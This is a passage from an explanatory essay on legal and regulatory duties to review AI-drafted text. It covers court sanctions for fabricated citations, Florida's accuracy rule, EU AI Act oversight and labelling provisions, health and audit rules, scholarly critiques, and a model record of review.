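Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a monetary amount above one dollar. The median amount was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These amounts include opponents' legal fees as well as fines, so they do not measure punishment alone.

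Lawyers can also lose the right to practise. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from appearing before it for six months. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports an indefinite suspension in November for a lawyer who had been dishonest about four invented cases. That lawyer had also neglected clients and owed more than $647,000 in court judgments, so the suspension is weak evidence of how a lawyer with a clean record would be punished for four fake citations.

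Much of the difference between penalties comes from what the lawyer did after someone spotted the problem. In *Couvrette*, counsel deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims they had supported, and the court treated this as a cover-up. Another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. These examples fit the pattern, though Vaquill chose them from the better-known cases.

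A lawyer's false citations can also harm the client. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce case from March 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court struck out a brief full of nonexistent or inaccurate citations and quotations, then dismissed the client's appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline.

### A duty that does not depend on AI

Several Florida courts had required people to disclose any use of AI and certify that their filings were accurate. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida replaced these local orders with a single rule. Under *In re* (2026), anyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June and applies to lawyers and to people representing themselves. After giving the signer notice and a chance to respond, a judge can reprimand them, strike the document, dismiss the case or order them to pay costs,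 among other sanctions.

Florida's rule sets a standard for the filing but lets the signer choose how to check it, so a lawyer who reads every case makes the same representation as one who runs a citation checker. The older part of the rule, which requires good grounds for a document, applies only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new part has no such qualification, so an honest mistake appears to breach it, although the judge can choose not to impose a sanction.

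The phrase "accurately cited" clearly covers the first two citation tests described earlier, whether a case exists and whether it is the one named. It is unclear whether the phrase also requires the case to support the sentence it follows. A careful signer would assume the phrase covers this too, since misrepresenting a case breaches the duty of candor anyway.

In a companion order, the court barred Florida's lower courts from requiring disclosure of AI use or separate certificates of accuracy. That seems sensible for accuracy, because a judge can learn from a disclosure which tool the lawyer used but not whether anyone read the cited cases. A rule limited to AI also invites argument about where an error came from.

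The Nebraska Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Smith* on 4 December 2026 shows why that argument is best avoided. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), a lawyer's brief in a criminal appeal cited two cases that did not exist. She admitted that she had not checked enough and could not explain how the citations got there, but denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that section. The court never established where the citations came from. It removed them and the arguments that relied on them, referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel, and repeated that lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI.

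The same court had taken this position in *Prososki*. Legal AI Governance's *Prososki v. Regan*, a summary of the ruling, adds that a failure to verify can satisfy the "knowingly" part of the duty of candor. A lawyer who never read a case therefore can't defend a false statement about it by saying they didn't know it was false.

An incident tracker run by the company Axis Intelligence listed *State v. Smith* as a generative AI failure, even though its entry accurately recorded the lawyer's denial and its published method excludes judgments that don't establish where a false citation came from. Counts of AI errors can therefore include errors that a person made.

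### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates oversight according to what an AI system is for. High-risk systems include many used to mark exams, screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. They also include tools that help judges research and apply the law, but not a law firm's own drafting tool. Article 14 requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

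Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness is a weak remedy. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that their automated aid was imperfect and followed its bad advice anyway. A developer would help the overseer more by putting the source beside each claim, which also fits the duty to make oversight effective.

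The Act sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in some police, border and asylum work. Few other legal rules specify how many people must check. The rule's value depends on the second person not knowing the first one's answer because, as discussed earlier, reviewers can miss the same errors.

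Under the 2024 text of the Act, Article 14 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as exams and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many guides still quote the original date, so an organisation should check the date for its own system in the Act's current consolidated version.

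### When review replaces a label

Article 50(4) of the Act requires an organisation to disclose when AI has generated or manipulated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. Disclosure isn't required if the text has been through "human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Both conditions must be met, so a news site that publishes AI summaries automatically can't avoid disclosure just by naming an editor. The rule could also cover a consulting firm's public report on hospital waiting times.

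This duty was also due to start on 2 August 2026, and the Commission's proposal did not change that date. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For large companies, the limit is the higher of the two.

The Act doesn't define human review, so an editor who compares each claim with its source and one who skims the page for typos could both say they have done it. A voluntary code of practice on labelling AI content is meant to help publishers apply the article. Under its first draft, from December 2025, those relying on the exemption would document the review and identify who holds editorial responsibility.

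Under Article 50(4), an article that an editor has genuinely checked can go out without a label even if the editor missed an invented quotation, though the publisher may be liable for defamation. Florida's rule depends on the result of the check, so a lawyer who checks just as genuinely but misses an invented case has made a false representation to the court.

Exempting reviewed text from labeling is a problem because it removes a warning to readers on the assumption that an editor has checked the text carefully. If the editor catches 40% of the errors in fluent drafts, most of the errors remain and readers no longer have the warning. Publishers still have a good argument for the exemption, since they don't label articles drafted by junior reporters, and a label on every AI-assisted text would soon mean little.

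### Doctors and auditors

California has a similar exemption for patient messages. Since January 2025, a clinic or hospital that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters has had to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. It can leave these out if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message. If the hospital in the running example were in California, it could omit the disclaimer from replies its doctors had read and reviewed. Under selective review, any reply that went out unread would need one.

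A Texas law in force since September 2025 lets health professionals use AI for diagnosis if they review every record the AI creates to the standard that the Texas Medical Board sets for medical records. They must also tell patients that they are using AI. A Texas hospital therefore could not check only the diagnostic records with low confidence scores, even if those scores were reliable.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for their decisions when they use AI. A doctor who follows an AI's recommendation should be ready to explain why. This is a stricter test than requiring a signature, because a doctor who accepted the recommendation without thinking cannot explain the decision.

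Auditors have the most developed rules on proving that a check took place, and most of these rules are older than generative AI. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board regulates auditors of listed companies. Its audit documentation standard, AS 1215, requires files that would let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The files must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when.

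If the audit file doesn't show that the team carried out a procedure, the firm needs other persuasive evidence that it did, and an oral explanation alone is not enough. An auditor who used AI to summarise 200 contracts and then checked 30 of them would have to record which 30 they checked, how they checked them and what they found. Few hospitals or law firms keep comparable records of their checks on AI drafts.

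### Does required oversight protect anyone?

Some legal scholars think these duties can do harm. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. In Green's view, the policies therefore give false reassurance and make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial systems, because a human will supposedly catch the mistakes.

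Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. For the hospital, that would mean measuring what share of errors the doctors catch before relying on that figure in a safety case. The experiments described earlier support the first part of the argument better for people approving fluent text than for people comparing a text with a source, who can catch most errors.

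The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone, mentioned earlier with the lender's overloaded reviewer. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examines how people assign blame after accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. Elish argues that a human operator who absorbs the blame protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

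Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what the human is for. The person might be there to correct errors, give reasons, treat people with dignity, slow the process down or take responsibility. A setup that suits one of these purposes may defeat another. A reviewer with 96 seconds for each case can slow a system down and take the blame, but can't reliably correct its errors. Crootof and colleagues want the law to regulate the person and the machine as one system, including the training, time and information the person gets.

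US court cases partly support the worry about blame. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 of Charlotin's cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. This doesn't prove that small firms make more mistakes, since they may file more of the relevant documents. But they have fewer people to share the checking, and the lawyer who signs the brief is punished while the company that sold the tool usually isn't.

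A signature still helps people harmed by an error, because it tells them where to start. If nobody is responsible by name, they have to work out whether to pursue the hospital, the software supplier or the company that trained the model, and each can blame the others. Bloomberg Government reports that in Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that had discovered their fake citations. The money went to the people who had done the extra work, and the sanctioned firm, which decides how much time its lawyers have, shared the cost.

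Responsibility also gives firms a reason to check, though typical fines are too small to be reason enough on their own. Suppose a lawyer who skips the check has a 5% chance of filing a fake citation, and a fake citation has a 50% chance of leading to a penalty. With the median payment of $3,000, skipping the check costs an average of $75 per brief, which is less than an hour of most lawyers' time. If the check takes an hour worth $300 and catches every fake, it is worth doing financially only when getting caught costs at least $12,000. Suspensions, fee awards and lost clients can easily cost more than that. Cases kept rising through 2025 despite well-publicised fines, and Charlotin attributes the later fall mainly to technology. There is therefore no clear evidence yet that sanctions have changed how carefully lawyers check.

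The critics' argument is strongest where the reviewer could not have found the error. It is fair to hold a lawyer responsible for citing an invented case, because looking up a case takes about a minute. It is much less fair to blame a doctor for a missing kidney warning if the hospital gave that doctor four minutes and no access to the ward's notes. In the doctor's case, the duty should fall at least partly on whoever set the workload. Article 26 of the AI Act is consistent with this, as is the American Bar Association's ethics opinion, which requires individual lawyers to check AI output and managing lawyers to set clear policies on using generative AI.

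### What a record of review should contain

A good record lets someone who wasn't there work out what the reviewer checked. It also protects a reviewer who lacked the time or sources for a proper check, because it shows the conditions they worked under. The record for a discharge letter might contain the following.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Draft and final versions | The tool's draft, its version number and the signed letter |
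| Sources available | Drug chart and ward notes, but no test results |
| Claims checked, and against what | Ramipril 2.5 mg, drug chart, entry for 3 March |
| Changes and reasons | Added a drug that the ward had stopped because of kidney damage |
| Matters of judgment | Left out the family history at the patient's request; treating doctor decided |
| Not checked | Date of the previous admission |
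| Reviewer and conditions | Name, date, 12 minutes, tenth letter that day |

Software can fill in most of this. It already has both versions of the letter, the time and the reviewer's name, and it can log which documents the doctor opened. The doctor has to add the reasons and anything left unchecked. Writing a note on every claim would take time away from checking, so the hospital could require one only for claims where an error would be most dangerous, such as doses and allergies.

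People will be more tempted to leave out the line for unchecked claims than any other, because it looks like an admission of carelessness. But without it, a later reader will assume that the reviewer checked everything. For the same reason, a letter sent unread under selective review should include the rule that exempted it from review and should not name a doctor as its reviewer.

If the reviewer used a checking tool, the record should state what the tool covered. Citation Lookup, a free service from the non-profit Free Law Project, finds the case that a citation points to. Hicks says that it looks up only the first citation in a longer passage. A note that reads "ran the brief through Citation Lookup" could mean that the lawyer checked only one case out of 30. A much more useful note would read "looked up all 30 citations and read the cited pages of 12."

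The reviewer should make the record while checking. A record written after a complaint is less convincing, and people remember routine work badly. The organisation also has to decide how long to keep these records and who can see them, since they may contain confidential information and a court may order their disclosure.

Records matter most when an error comes to light. The Ninth Circuit wants lawyers who discover an error to tell the court and their opponents immediately and disclose where it came from, which is difficult if nobody knows who checked which citation. In 2023 a Colorado lawyer who had found fake cases in a motion kept quiet about them and then falsely blamed an intern. The lawyer was suspended for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve.
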